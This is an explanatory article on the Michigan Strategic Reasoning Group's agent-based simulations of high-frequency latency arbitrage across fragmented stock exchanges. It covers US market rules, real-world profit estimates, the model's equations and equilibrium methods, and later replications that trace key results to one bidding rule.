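# The Strategic Reasoning Group's models of high-frequency trading and latency arbitrage

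## Fast traders, separate exchanges and the Michigan research

High-frequency trading is computerised trading that profits from small advantages in speed. Its practitioners trade in great volume, hold each position for milliseconds or less, and usually end the day with no open positions. One of their techniques is latency arbitrage, where latency is the time a trader needs to receive, process and act on new information. When the same share has different prices on two exchanges and slower traders cannot yet see this, a fast trader buys at the lower price, sells at the higher one and keeps the difference without risk.

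From 2013 to 2017, Elaine Wah, Michael Wellman and colleagues in the Strategic Reasoning Group, a computer science group at the University of Michigan, built simulated stock markets to find out whether fast traders help or harm other investors. They concluded that latency arbitrage mostly does harm, and Wah and Wellman (2016) gave the fullest account in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*. In most of the settings they tried, the fast trader made ordinary investors worse off and reduced the total gains from trade, even counting its own profit. Splitting trade between two exchanges did no harm by itself. A market that collected orders over a short interval and cleared them together produced larger gains. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the model in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* and found that many of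 these conclusions depend on one detail of how the simulated investors behave.

### The order book

Someone who wants to buy a share can send an exchange a limit order, which states the highest price they will pay. A seller's limit order states the lowest price they will accept. Orders that can't be matched immediately wait in the order book. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the book holds buy orders at $10.00 and $9.99 and sell orders at $10.04 and $10.05. The bid is $10.00, the ask is $10.04 and the spread is four cents. If a new seller will accept $10.00, the exchange immediately matches their order with the waiting $10.00 buy order, and the trade takes place at the waiting order's price. If the seller wants at least $10.02, their order waits in the book, where it becomes the new ask and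 narrows the spread to two cents.

Economists call this arrangement a continuous double auction. It is double because buyers and sellers both name prices, and continuous because the exchange matches each order on arrival if it can. Every US stock exchange that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues counted runs one. When several waiting orders have the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first, so even a tiny lead counts. "Winning a race by one microsecond is as good as winning by a minute," Wellman said in the University of Michigan's release *High-frequency trading tactic lowers investor profits* (2013).

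### One share, eighteen exchanges

Eight exchanges traded US-listed stocks in 2005. By June 2026 there were 17, with three more approved but not yet open, according to *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a rule proposal from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of the three, the Texas Stock Exchange, opened in Dallas at the end of July, as Revell (2026) reported in *Y'all Street launches*, so there are now at least 18. Gayed (2026), citing the proposal in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that ten of the 17 each handled less than 1% of the dollar volume in January 2026. More than half of all trading now happens off the exchanges, in private trading systems and inside brokers' own operations.

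This fragmentation means that a buyer on one exchange can miss a better price on another. The SEC adopted Regulation NMS (for "national market system") in 2005 to link the exchanges. Each exchange reports its best bid and ask to a Securities Information Processor (SIP), which publishes the highest bid and lowest ask in the country as the National Best Bid and Offer (NBBO). Rule 611 of the regulation requires trading venues to guard against "trade-throughs", which are trades at a price worse than the best quote displayed on another exchange. A venue that cannot match the best price must pass the order on or send it back. The rule covers only price, so an order that has waited longest on one exchange has no priority over a newer one at the same price elsewhere.

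According to its fact sheet, *Regulation NMS Reforms* (2026), the SEC proposed on 11 June 2026 to rescind Rule 611, the trade-through rule, and Rule 610(e), which discourages "crossed" quotes, where the bid on one exchange is higher than the ask on another. The SEC says the trade-through rule raises costs and keeps surplus exchanges in business, because brokers must take account of every exchange's best quote. It has not yet decided, but Gayed reports that Jamie Selway, the SEC's trading director, said in October that the end of Rule 611 was "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027.

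Both rules matter to the Michigan work. The group's model sends orders to the exchange showing the best price in the NBBO, as Rule 611 encourages, and a latency arbitrageur profits from crossed quotes. Repeal would not necessarily make the model obsolete. Brokers would still owe their customers a duty of best execution, which in the SEC's view makes the trade-through rule unnecessary, so most orders would presumably still go to the best visible price. Brokers would have more discretion, though, and could cut their links to the smallest exchanges.

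### Knowing the public quote before the public

The NBBO is always slightly out of date, because the SIP needs time to gather the quotes, compare them and send out the result. Exchanges also sell their quotes directly, through faster private feeds. A firm that buys these feeds and rents space for its computers in the exchanges' data centres gets the quotes sooner and can compute the NBBO itself. If the SIP takes δ milliseconds, a firm that takes less than δ knows the next NBBO while traders who rely on the SIP still see the old one.

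Suppose the order book above is exchange A's, with a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.04, and exchange B has a bid of $9.99 and an ask of $10.05. A seller on B now posts an order at $10.01, but the public quote still shows $10.04 as the lowest ask until the SIP catches up. Before it does, an investor arrives who will pay up to $10.03. The public quote shows no seller at that price, so her broker leaves the order on A, where it becomes the new bid. A's bid of $10.03 is now above B's ask of $10.01, and a fast trader who sees both buys on B, sells on A and makes two cents. With an up-to-date NBBO, the investor's order would have gone to B, and she would have paid $10.01.

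In this example, two cents move from the investor to the fast trader. The same buyer and seller still end up trading, so the total gain from trade is unchanged. The Michigan group makes the stronger claim that such trades can also reduce the total gain, and showing this requires a model in which many investors arrive one after another.

A fast trader keeps its advantage only until a faster one appears. A second firm can work out what the first is about to see, a third can do the same to the second, and the exchanges' matching rules reward each gain in speed. Wah and Wellman cite an estimate by the Tabb Group, a research firm, that trading companies spent about $1.5 billion on cutting latency in 2013 alone. They also describe how a microwave network made Spread Networks' fibre-optic cable obsolete in less than two years, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Wellman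 complained in 2013 that all this happens faster than anything relevant happens in the real world.

### The group and its reasons for simulating

Wellman is a professor of computer science whose work overlaps with economics, and he had long experience designing electronic markets. In July 2009 he was already arguing on his blog that markets should clear at short intervals to stop the speed race. Wah was his doctoral student and the first author of the 2013 paper *Latency Arbitrage, Market Fragmentation, and Efficiency*, which introduced the two-market model. That December they joined the law professor Michael Barr and the finance professor Uday Rajan in a letter making the case for such markets to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator (Wah, Barr and colleagues, 2013).

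In 2015 Wah and Wellman, with Dylan Hurd, modelled fast and slow traders who choose between a continuous market and one that clears at intervals. The 2016 paper replaced the 2013 original, in which every simulated investor followed one fixed strategy, and let investors adopt whichever strategies were profitable. A 2017 paper with Mason Wright studied market makers, traders who stand ready both to buy and to sell. By the time the 2016 paper appeared, Wah had moved to IEX, a stock exchange operator that deliberately delays incoming orders to reduce the advantage of fast traders. Her new employer therefore had a commercial interest in the question, though the main conclusions date from before the move.

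Exchanges record every order, but researchers had studied those records for years without reaching agreement. In Wah and Wellman's survey of earlier work, some researchers found that automated trading makes shares cheaper and easier to trade, while others found that certain high-frequency strategies directly hurt ordinary investors. The main reason to simulate is that records show only what traders did under the rules in force. They cannot show what the same investors would have gained with one exchange instead of two, with no fast trader, or in a market that clears once a second.

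Economists usually answer such what-if questions with equations. Here the answer depends on who receives which message when, and Wah and Wellman judged that equations with that much detail would be impossible to solve. A simulation can step through the events instead. An order reaches an exchange, the exchange changes its quote, and the SIP publishes the change δ milliseconds later. During that delay, each trader acts on the information that has reached it. The researchers can then remove the fast trader, run the same market again and compare the results.

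The drawback of this freedom is that the investors are invented, so the results can only be as good as the behaviour the researchers give them. According to Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, the SEC has said that market simulations are not yet mature enough to guide its policy, citing concerns that include validation and the unpredictability of human behaviour.

### How much money is at stake

Estimates of what latency arbitrage earns in real markets run from under $300 million a year to about $5 billion, and much of the spread comes from researchers using one name for different things. (A still larger figure, $21 billion, appears in the university's 2013 release as the yearly value of latency arbitrage. In the group's papers it is an estimate for all trading on speed advantages.)

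Wah made her own estimate in a separate 2016 paper, *How Prevalent and Profitable are Latency Arbitrage Opportunities on U.S. Stock Exchanges?* Her definition is the closest to the model. As Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets*, she searched the SEC's market data for every interval in which the bid on one exchange was higher than the ask on another, and added up what an infinitely fast trader could have made. The total was about $3.03 billion for S&P 500 stocks in 2014. The Reuters story *Potential profit from U.S. 'latency arbitrage' trading may be $3 billion* reports that she counted roughly 69 such opportunities per stock per day, with a median duration of 0.87 seconds, and that she thought her measure of duration was probably too high.

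Those numbers work out to around $350 per opening. Firms in this business compete over microseconds, so if that much money had been available for most of a second, somebody would have taken it. More likely, many of the openings were not usable. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) make the same objection in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*: Wah could not observe which price gaps a trader could have exploited, so her figure is best read as an upper bound, and only for gaps in the price of a single share.

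An ordinary order record leaves out failed attempts, so a race for an out-of-date quote looks like a single trade. For their own study, for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Aquilina and colleagues avoided this problem by obtaining the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including failures, for the 350 shares of the FTSE 350 index in the autumn of 2015. The data contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers define a race as an event in which at least one trader's attempt to trade or cancel succeeds and another trader's attempt arrives too late.

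Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest shares. The winner was most commonly ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was only about £2, but races made up around a fifth of trading volume, and they calculate that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The prizes add up to about £60 million a year in the UK. The $5 billion figure is a worldwide extrapolation, which assumes that race profits have the same relation to trading volume elsewhere as in London. It also covers more than price gaps between exchanges. A race can start when the price of a related security, such as a share index future, moves, even if every exchange quote is public instantly.

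In *How rigged are stock markets?*, Robert Bartlett and Justin McCrary studied something much narrower, the delay of the SIP itself. They used new timestamps, accurate to the microsecond, that show when an exchange changed a quote and when the SIP processed the change. For the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index between August 2015 and June 2016, the average delay was 1,128 microseconds, a little over a thousandth of a second. They compared each trade made at the SIP's price with what the NBBO would have been without the delay. Weighted by size, 97% of these trades took place when the two prices were the same. Someone who traded against every out-of-date quote worth taking would have made $14.4 million in those eleven months, before costs. They estimate the total for the whole US market at between $230 million and $300 million a year.

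Bartlett and McCrary provide the strongest evidence against the view that exploiting the SIP's delay is highly profitable. They conclude that the delay cannot explain the money spent on speed, since earning the spread on the same trades would have been worth over 2,500 times as much. They caution that their data begin in mid-2015, so the delay may have been more lucrative before then, and that they did not measure other kinds of sniping. They also note that the Michigan researchers address a different question by studying crossed markets.

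Tivnan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation MITRE and the University of Vermont, dispute this account even for the SIP. They recorded the SIP and the direct feeds side by side from one data centre in New Jersey, whereas Bartlett and McCrary had to reconstruct the direct quotes from SIP records. In their data for the same index in 2016, 22% of trades took place while the two feeds showed different prices, and the price differences came to $160 million over the year. Part of the gap between 22% and 3% arises because Bartlett and McCrary counted only trades made at the SIP's price and weighted them by size. The $160 million combines cases where either feed showed the better price, so it does not measure anyone's profit. About $38 million of it comes from cases where the better price was on the slow public feed.

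## How the two-market model works

Wah and Wellman designed their model to measure both what latency arbitrageurs earn and what other investors gain or lose, because estimates of arbitrageurs' profits don't show how other investors fare. The model has one stock, two exchanges that each run a continuous double auction, a national best bid and offer (NBBO) that lags by δ time steps, and a single, infinitely fast latency arbitrageur. The other participants are between 24 and 238 background traders, simulated investors with their own reasons to hold or sell the stock.

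In the 2013 version, which Wah and colleagues attached to their letter to the futures regulator, each trader arrives once and places one order by a fixed rule. In the 2016 version, *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, traders return many times, build up holdings and choose among 11 strategies.

### What the share is worth to each trader

A trader's valuation has a part common to everyone and a private part. The common part is the fundamental value r_t, which stands for what the share is worth at step t in the light of the news:

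r_t = max{0, κr̄ + (1 − κ)r_{t−1} + u_t}

Here r̄ is the long-run mean, 100,000, and u_t is a random shock with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 2,236. The parameter κ sets how strongly the value returns to its mean. At κ = 0.05, each step closes 5% of the gap between the value and the mean, before the next shock is added.

Any share a trader still holds at the last step, T, is worth r_T, so an arriving trader has to forecast that final value. It knows r̄, κ and the current r_t, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues write its forecast as

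r̂_t = (1 − (1 − κ)^{T−t}) r̄ + (1 − κ)^{T−t} r_t

The weight on the current value, (1 − κ)^{T−t}, is tiny for most of a run. In the runs with κ = 0.05, which last 15,000 steps, it is only about 0.6% with 100 steps to go. Until near the end, every trader therefore forecasts a value very close to 100,000, and news hardly affects the orders. Traders in the 2013 model instead valued the share at its current fundamental value plus or minus a private deviation, so news affected every new order.

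The private part of the valuation depends on how many shares the trader already has. For each trader the simulator draws 20 numbers from a normal distribution, again with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 2,236, and sorts them from highest to lowest:

Θ = (θ^{−9}, …, θ^0, θ^1, …, θ^{10})

A trader can own up to ten shares or be short up to ten, meaning it has sold shares it did not own. With a position of q shares, it values one more at r̂_t + θ^{q+1} and the last one it has at r̂_t + θ^q. Because the θ values are sorted from highest to lowest, each extra share is worth no more to the trader than the one before. This could represent an investor who dislikes having too much money in one company, or one who needs cash.

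Suppose a buyer has a private value of 600 for its next share, and a seller has a private value of −200 for the share it gives up. If they trade at price p and the share's final value is r_T, the buyer gains r_T + 600 − p and the seller gains p − r_T + 200. The total surplus is 800, because p and r_T cancel out. A different price would change how the traders split the 800 but not the total, so total surplus depends only on who ends up with the shares.

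At the end of a run, a trader's surplus is its cash, plus the value of its holdings at r_T per share, plus the private value of those holdings. The arbitrageur has no private values and always sells what it buys, so its surplus is its cash. In the 2013 version, each trader had a single private valuation for a single share, and Wah and Wellman discounted gains by about 45% for every second an order waited. The 2016 version has no such discount.

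### How the traders bid

Traders arrive at random. On arrival, a trader cancels its previous order if that is still waiting, and a coin toss decides whether it will try to buy or sell one share. If the trade would take it past the ten-share limit, it does nothing. Otherwise it draws a margin s, the surplus it will demand, at random between R_min and R_max. A buyer bids its valuation minus s, and a seller asks its valuation plus s. A buyer with a valuation of 100,600 and a margin of 1,000 bids 99,600. This is called bid shading. A larger margin earns more from a trade but makes the trade less likely.

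These are zero-intelligence traders, which neither learn nor try to predict what others will do. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced the idea in 1993 to show that a market's rules can partly substitute for clever participants. The traders in the 2013 model were close to the original design, and all had margins between 0 and 2,000.

Wah and Wellman added the greedy threshold η, a number between 0 and 1, to the 2016 version of the model. A trader that could get at least a fraction η of its requested surplus at the current quote "would simply take that quote rather than posting a limit order". Setting η to 1 is the same as having no threshold. For example, if the buyer who wants a surplus of 1,000 sees a share offered at 100,150, buying it immediately yields 450. With η = 0.4, the buyer needs only 400 and accepts. With η = 0.6, it needs 600, so it posts its bid of 99,600 and waits.

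Wah and Wellman do not specify which quote the trader looks at when there are two exchanges and an NBBO, or what price it then puts on its order, although both are clear enough in a single market. Much of the later dispute about the model's results is about this omission.

Their 11 strategies are combinations of R_min, R_max and η. The lowest range of margins that a trader asks for is 0 to 125, and the widest is 0 to 2,500. Seven strategies have η = 1, three have η = 0.4 and one has η = 0.6.

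### Routing orders by an old quote

Half of the traders have exchange 1 as their home market and half have exchange 2. A trader sees its home exchange's quotes immediately and the NBBO with a delay, but never the other exchange's own quotes. Write ASK_1 for the lowest ask on exchange 1 and ASK_N for the lowest ask in the NBBO. A buy order at price p from a trader on exchange 1 goes to exchange 2 only if

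p ≥ ASK_N and ASK_N < ASK_1

A buy order goes to the other market only if the NBBO shows that it would trade there immediately, at a better price than any seller offers in the trader's home market. Sell orders follow the same rule in reverse.

A change in quotes takes δ time steps to reach the NBBO, and during that delay orders can be misrouted in two ways. An order may be kept on its home exchange although a matching order has just arrived on the other one. An order may also be sent to the other exchange for an offer that is no longer there, and miss a match on its home exchange. With δ = 0, neither error can occur, and the arbitrageur has no opportunities to exploit.

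The arbitrageur compares BID\*, the higher of the two exchanges' bids, with ASK\*, the lower of their asks. It acts when

BID\* > (1 + α) ASK\*

where α is a minimum size for the gap. It then sends a buy order to the exchange with the lower ask and a sell order to the exchange with the higher bid, both priced at the midpoint of BID\* and ASK\*. Each trades at the price of the order already waiting, so the profit is BID\* − ASK\*. To make the arbitrageur infinitely fast, the simulator gives it a turn at the end of every event that could create an opening.

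The value of α is uncertain. Wah and Wellman write that in 2016 they set it low enough for any price difference to count. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues used 0.001, which they found in the 2013 paper and the group's released code. With prices near 100,000, an arbitrageur with that setting ignores gaps of up to about 100. These gaps are small compared with the differences in private values, so the choice of α probably has little effect on profits.

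Wah and Wellman give the same worked example in both papers, with small numbers for simplicity:

1. The NBBO is (104, 110), meaning a best bid of 104 and a best ask of 110. A trader whose home is exchange 1 wants to sell at 105. No one is bidding that much, so the order waits on exchange 1.
2. The true best quotes are now (104, 105), but the NBBO still shows (104, 110).
3. One step later, a trader whose home is exchange 2 wants to buy at 109. According to the NBBO the cheapest seller wants 110, so this order waits on exchange 2.
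4. Exchange 2 now has a bid of 109 and exchange 1 has an ask of 105. The arbitrageur sends an order to buy at 107 to exchange 1 and an order to sell at 107 to exchange 2. It buys at 105, sells at 109 and earns 4.

Without the arbitrageur, both orders would have stayed in their order books, and each trader might later have traded with someone else. Whether that would have been better for the two traders and for everyone else depends on who arrived next.

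### Three environments and four kinds of market

Wah and Wellman ran the model in three environments, which differ in the number of traders, how often they arrive, the strength of mean reversion and the length of a run.

| Environment | Traders | Average steps between a trader's arrivals | κ | Steps per run | NBBO delays (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 0.05 | 15,000 | 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 600, 700, 900 |
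| 2 | 238 | 200 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0, 50, 100 |
| 3 | 58 | 200 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |

For environments 2 and 3, Wah and Wellman's table lists an arrival rate of 0.0005 per step, or one arrival every 2,000 steps, while their text has 0.005, or one every 200. The table's figure is almost certainly a misprint. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues used 0.005 and closely reproduced the published surplus for a single exchange in both environments.

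These delays are long compared with the pace of trading. In environments 1 and 2, about 1.2 traders arrive at each step, so an NBBO that is 100 steps old leaves out around 120 arrivals. In environment 3 it leaves out about 29, and in the 2013 version it would have left out seven or eight. Environment 1 is the most extreme case because its traders return every 20 steps on average and cancel their old orders when they do. Fewer than 1% of the orders behind a quote there can still be waiting after 100 steps, the shortest nonzero delay that Wah and Wellman tried in that environment.

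The researchers also chose the three environments to give the arbitrageur plenty of opportunities and to reproduce the main patterns of the 2013 results when all traders kept to one fixed strategy. Agreement between the environments is therefore weak evidence that the 2013 findings hold in general, but the environments can show whether those findings still hold once traders adapt their bidding.

In each environment, Wah and Wellman compared four kinds of market:

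- two exchanges with the arbitrageur
- two exchanges without it
- one exchange with a continuous double auction
- one exchange with a frequent call market, which collects orders and clears them together every δ steps

Comparing the two-exchange markets with and without the arbitrageur isolates the effect of latency arbitrage. Comparing two exchanges without the arbitrageur to one continuous exchange isolates the effect of fragmentation, and comparing the two single-exchange markets isolates the effect of the clearing rule. In 2013 Wah and Wellman used the same four markets in one environment, with 250 traders and 200 runs for each delay. They fed identical streams of orders into all four, so any difference came from the market's design. In the 2016 study, traders could bid differently in each market, so a difference in surplus combined the direct effect of the design with the traders' response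 to it.

### Letting the traders choose their strategies

Investors who kept losing money to an arbitrageur would presumably change how they bid, which a model with one fixed strategy can't allow for. In 2016 Wah and Wellman therefore looked for equilibria, in which no trader can gain by being the only one to switch strategies. They used simulations to estimate what each strategy earns, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

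A profile specifies how many traders use each strategy. Wah and Wellman began with the 11 profiles in which every trader uses the same strategy. They simulated each profile repeatedly and recorded the average surplus, then moved on to profiles in which a single trader uses a different strategy. Once they had simulated every combination of strategies from a small set, they calculated the equilibria of the game restricted to that set.

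Many of these equilibria are mixed, meaning each trader picks its strategy at random with certain probabilities. For example, in one equilibrium for the single continuous exchange in environment 1, traders choose margins of 1,000 to 2,000 with probability 0.507 and margins of 0 to 2,500 with probability 0.493, with η = 0.4 in both cases.

An equilibrium of the restricted game is only a candidate, because a strategy outside the set might do better. To test it, Wah and Wellman simulated one trader switching to each of the omitted strategies while the others kept theirs. If any switch raised that trader's payoff, they rejected the candidate, added the most profitable new strategy to the set and solved the larger game. If none did, they accepted the candidate. They stopped once they had confirmed at least one equilibrium and followed up the rejected candidates, up to a limit on the number of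 strategies in the mix.

There were 45 games, counting each delay and kind of market separately, and each had one to three confirmed equilibria. For each equilibrium, the researchers drew 500 assignments of strategies to traders and simulated each assignment 100 times, for a total of 50,000 runs. Where a game had more than one equilibrium, their graphs show only the one with the highest total surplus.

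This analysis would be impossible with the full number of traders. Every trader has the same options, so a profile only specifies how many traders use each strategy. Even so, with 11 strategies, there are 131,128,140 profiles for 24 traders and about 2 × 10^17 for 238. Wah and Wellman therefore approximated every game by a four-player game, which has 1,001 profiles.

The researchers used deviation-preserving reduction, a technique that Bryce Wiedenbeck and Wellman published in 2012. Each of the four players represents one trader when choosing its own strategy, and treats the other three players as the rest of the market. In environment 3, the other 57 traders divide into three blocks of 19. To find what a player earns from strategy A when the other three use B, B and C, the researchers simulate the full market with one trader using A, 38 using B and 19 using C. The payoff to a trader who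 switches strategy alone therefore comes from a full-sized market. The reduction leaves out finer mixtures, such as 30 traders using B and 27 using C. In environment 1, the remaining 23 traders don't divide evenly by three, so the method needs an extra rule for uneven groups.

Wah and Wellman acknowledge the limits of this procedure. The reduction has given good approximations in other games, but it is not guaranteed to do so here. They could not search every profile, so there may be other equilibria in which the market behaves differently. Adding a twelfth strategy might also break an equilibrium found among the 11.

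The group's later work shows that the last of these worries is realistic. In *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mascioli, Gu and colleagues rebuilt Wah's simulator and trained a neural network by trial and error to adjust its margin and threshold to market conditions. In three single-exchange environments, the network earned 8 to 12% more than zero-intelligence traders using equilibrium strategies from the group's earlier studies.

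## What latency arbitrage and fragmentation do in the model

In their 2013 paper, Wah and Wellman found that latency arbitrage reduced the total gains from trade whenever the public quote was delayed. Of the continuous markets, two exchanges without an arbitrageur produced the largest gains, followed by a single exchange. Two exchanges with an arbitrageur produced the smallest, even counting the arbitrageur's profit. The differences were statistically significant at every nonzero delay.

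Wellman said in *High-frequency trading tactic lowers investor profits* that this form of arbitrage "serves no social purpose". The paper's measurements are a little more mixed. The arbitrageur widened the spread, but orders filled up to about 30 milliseconds sooner, and trades took place closer to the share's fundamental value. The 2013 surplus figures already include the benefit of faster trading, because they discount gains that arrive late, so it isn't a separate point in the arbitrageur's favor.

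### What investors lose

In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, where background traders choose how to bid, those in environment 1 together earn 10,373 without the arbitrageur and 5,919 with it when the delay is 100 steps. They lose 4,454 and the arbitrageur makes 3,487, so combined earnings fall by 967.

| Environment and delay | Investors, no arbitrageur | Investors, with arbitrageur | Arbitrageur's profit | Total with arbitrageur |
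|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, delay 100 | 10,373 | 5,919 | 3,487 | 9,406 |
| 1, delay 600 | 11,128 | 7,459 | 4,349 | 11,808 |
| 2, delay 100 | 136,542 | 124,012 | 2,888 | 126,900 |
| 3, delay 100 | 29,277 | 25,070 | 1,763 | 26,833 |

The total is lower with the arbitrageur in 12 of the 13 combinations of environment and nonzero delay. The exception is delay 600 in environment 1. In environment 2 at delay 100, investors lose more than four times what the arbitrageur earns.

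These figures come from the equilibrium with the highest total surplus in each market, and choosing a different equilibrium can change the conclusion. At delay 100 in environment 1, the market without the arbitrageur has another equilibrium, in which investors earn only 9,400. With the arbitrageur present, it and the investors together earn 9,406, so on this comparison arbitrage redistributes surplus without reducing it. In environment 3 at delay 50, the two equilibria without the arbitrageur yield 29,479 and 18,704, a much larger difference than the one between the best equilibria with and without the arbitrageur.

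In environment 1, investors do worse with the arbitrageur whichever two-exchange equilibria are compared. They earn at most 7,459 in any equilibrium with it and at least 8,641 in any without it. I would put much more weight on that result than on the size of the overall loss.

The arbitrageur takes between a third and two-fifths of all gains in environment 1, but only 2 to 7% in the other two. Wah and Wellman attribute the difference to mean reversion. Where the fundamental value returns to its mean more slowly, waiting orders face more adverse selection, the risk of being filled just when news has made their price bad. Investors in those environments respond to the arbitrageur by shading their bids more, which protects them.

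Their own tables fit this explanation poorly. In environment 1, investors' average margin is 258 to 572 higher with the arbitrageur at five of the seven delays. In environments 2 and 3, it is never more than 119 higher. Something else must explain the larger increases in environment 1, and the later replication suggests a likely cause.

In most settings, the arbitrageur also makes trading harder. Spreads are generally widest when it is present, and orders usually take longest to fill, the reverse of the 2013 result on speed. The differences in waiting time are small, at most one or two steps in environment 1. A longer delay creates more openings for arbitrage, but the number of arbitrage trades doesn't grow, because investors learn to accept existing quotes instead of leaving orders for the arbitrageur to pick off.

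### How an extra trade can reduce the total

A trader who brings willing buyers and sellers together can make the whole market poorer. Wah and Wellman show this with a small example in which everyone bids their true valuation. Two sell offers are waiting, at prices of 8 and 11 (inferred from the example's totals). Two buyers are about to arrive, with valuations of 9 and 15.

If the buyer at 9 arrives first, she takes the offer at 8, for a gain of 1. The buyer at 15 then has to take the offer at 11, for a gain of 4, so the two trades yield 5 in total. If the buyer at 15 arrives first, he takes the offer at 8, for a gain of 7. The buyer at 9 won't pay 11, so there is only one trade, but the total gain is higher.

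The best outcome is for the buyer willing to pay the most to trade with the seller willing to accept the least, and for the other two traders to stay out. A continuous market matches compatible orders as soon as they arrive, so the buyer at 9 trades with a seller who would have produced a larger gain by trading with another buyer.

Separate exchanges can prevent this by accident. Suppose both sell offers are on exchange 1, but the one at 8 is so new that the public quote still shows 11. The buyer at 9, whose home market is exchange 2, sees no offer at or below 9, so her order waits on exchange 2. The buyer at 15 then arrives on exchange 1 and takes the offer at 8, which yields the full gain of 7.

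With an arbitrageur present, the buyer at 9 trades immediately, because the arbitrageur buys at 8 and sells to her at 9, earning 1. The buyer at 15 then has to pay 11, and the total falls back to 5, including the arbitrageur's profit. In effect, the arbitrageur joins the two exchanges into one continuous market and restores the hasty matching that their separation had prevented.

Bid shading can also prevent bad trades. If the buyer at 9 demanded a surplus of 2, she would bid 7 and miss the offer at 8, leaving it for the buyer at 15. This may explain the exception at delay 600. In the equilibrium with the arbitrageur, 97% of investors choose the widest range of margins, and the average margin is 1,257, against 845 without the arbitrageur. These larger margins, rather than the arbitrage itself, probably raise the total. In the other two equilibria that Wah and Wellman found with the arbitrageur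 at this delay, the total is below 11,128.

### Traders who learn from prices

If separate exchanges help by blocking bad trades, they should help less when traders make fewer such trades. Duffin and Cartlidge (2019) tested this on the 2013 model in *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*. They rebuilt the model, ran each setting 1,000 times and got the same ranking of the continuous markets, with surplus figures close to the originals.

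They then varied the maximum margin from the original 2,000 and, for simplicity, replaced the moving fundamental value with a fixed set of valuations from 63,000 to 137,000. At a maximum margin of 2,000, roughly 65% of the orders filled on a single exchange came from traders who would have stayed out at the price that balances supply and demand. Separate exchanges helped by blocking such trades, but at maximum margins of 12,000 or more, a single exchange did better.

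This objection applies mainly to the 2013 paper, where a margin of 2,000 was only a fifth of the standard deviation of investors' private valuations. In the 2016 version, investors can and often do choose margins of up to 2,500, more than the standard deviation of 2,236.

Duffin and Cartlidge also replaced the zero-intelligence traders with "zero-intelligence plus" (ZIP) traders, a design Dave Cliff published in 1997. A ZIP trader starts with a random profit margin and adjusts it by a simple learning rule, moving its price towards or away from the latest order in the market. With these traders, the effects of arbitrage and fragmentation reversed. Without an arbitrageur, total surplus on two exchanges fell steadily as the delay grew. When an arbitrageur was present, total surplus rose above the level of a single exchange, while the investors' share fell only slightly.

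The arrival-order example suggests why. ZIP traders learn to bid near the price that balances supply and demand, so few of the possible trades are bad. A delayed quote then mostly keeps apart buyers and sellers who ought to trade, and the arbitrageur helps them by connecting them. Duffin and Cartlidge argue that ZIP traders are also the more realistic model of human traders. But they did not check whether a ZIP trader could gain by switching to another strategy, a check that Wah and Wellman made for their own traders in 2016.

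### Rebuilding the 2016 model

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2016 results. They ran every continuous-market setting 500,000 times, ten times as many as in the original study. From these runs they repeatedly drew samples of the original size and checked whether the published average fell within the range that covered 95% of the sample averages. They first tried this test on their own model, where it wrongly reported a mismatch between two sets of runs from identical code about 5 to 8% of the time, compared with 17 to 49% for a standard t-test.

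Their model matched investors' surplus on a single exchange in all three environments, but it matched none of the settings with a delay. The main cause of the mismatch appears to be the greedy threshold η, under which a trader accepts the current quote if it offers enough of the surplus the trader wants.

The replicators found that the group's simulation code, released in 2016, used a different version of the rule from the one they had assumed. They had assumed that a trader looks at both its home exchange's quotes and the NBBO and, if the best of these is good enough, bids exactly that price. In the released code, a trader looks only at its home exchange and, if the quote there is good enough, sets its limit at its full valuation, demanding no surplus.

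On a single exchange the two rules have the same effect, because the order fills at once at the waiting order's price, however high the buyer's limit. With two exchanges and a late quote, they can lead to very different trades. Suppose a buyer has a valuation of 100,600 and wants a surplus of 1,000, but will settle for 400. Her home exchange has an offer at 100,150. The NBBO shows a better offer at 100,100 on the other exchange, but that offer is already gone.

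Under the released code's rule, the buyer sets her limit at 100,600 and the router sends her order to the other exchange, where it waits. The arbitrageur buys at 100,150 on her home exchange and sells to her at 100,600, making 450 while the buyer gains nothing. Under the replicators' rule, she bids 100,100. The router still sends her order to the wrong exchange, but her bid is now below the 100,150 offer on her home exchange, so the arbitrageur can't profit by trading between them.

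The table compares the rules in environment 1 at a delay of 100. The last row shows the replicators' model with only the threshold rule changed to match the released code.

| Version | Investors, single exchange | Investors, two exchanges, no arbitrageur | Investors, two exchanges, with arbitrageur | Arbitrageur's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2016) | 10,383 | 10,373 | 5,919 | 3,487 |
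| Replicators' rule | 10,425 | 12,353 | 11,087 | 477 |
| Released code's rule | 10,425 | 10,165 | 4,886 | 4,279 |

With the released code's rule, the model still fails the statistical test wherever there is a delay, but it reproduces nearly all the original rankings for surplus. Wah and Wellman therefore probably used this rule or something close to it. The rule also explains the arbitrageur's huge profits in environment 1 better than mean reversion does. The delayed public quote there is nearly always wrong, and the rule sends many investors to the wrong exchange with orders priced at their full valuation. Under the replicators' rule, the arbitrageur's share of all gains in that environment drops to between 4% and 8%.

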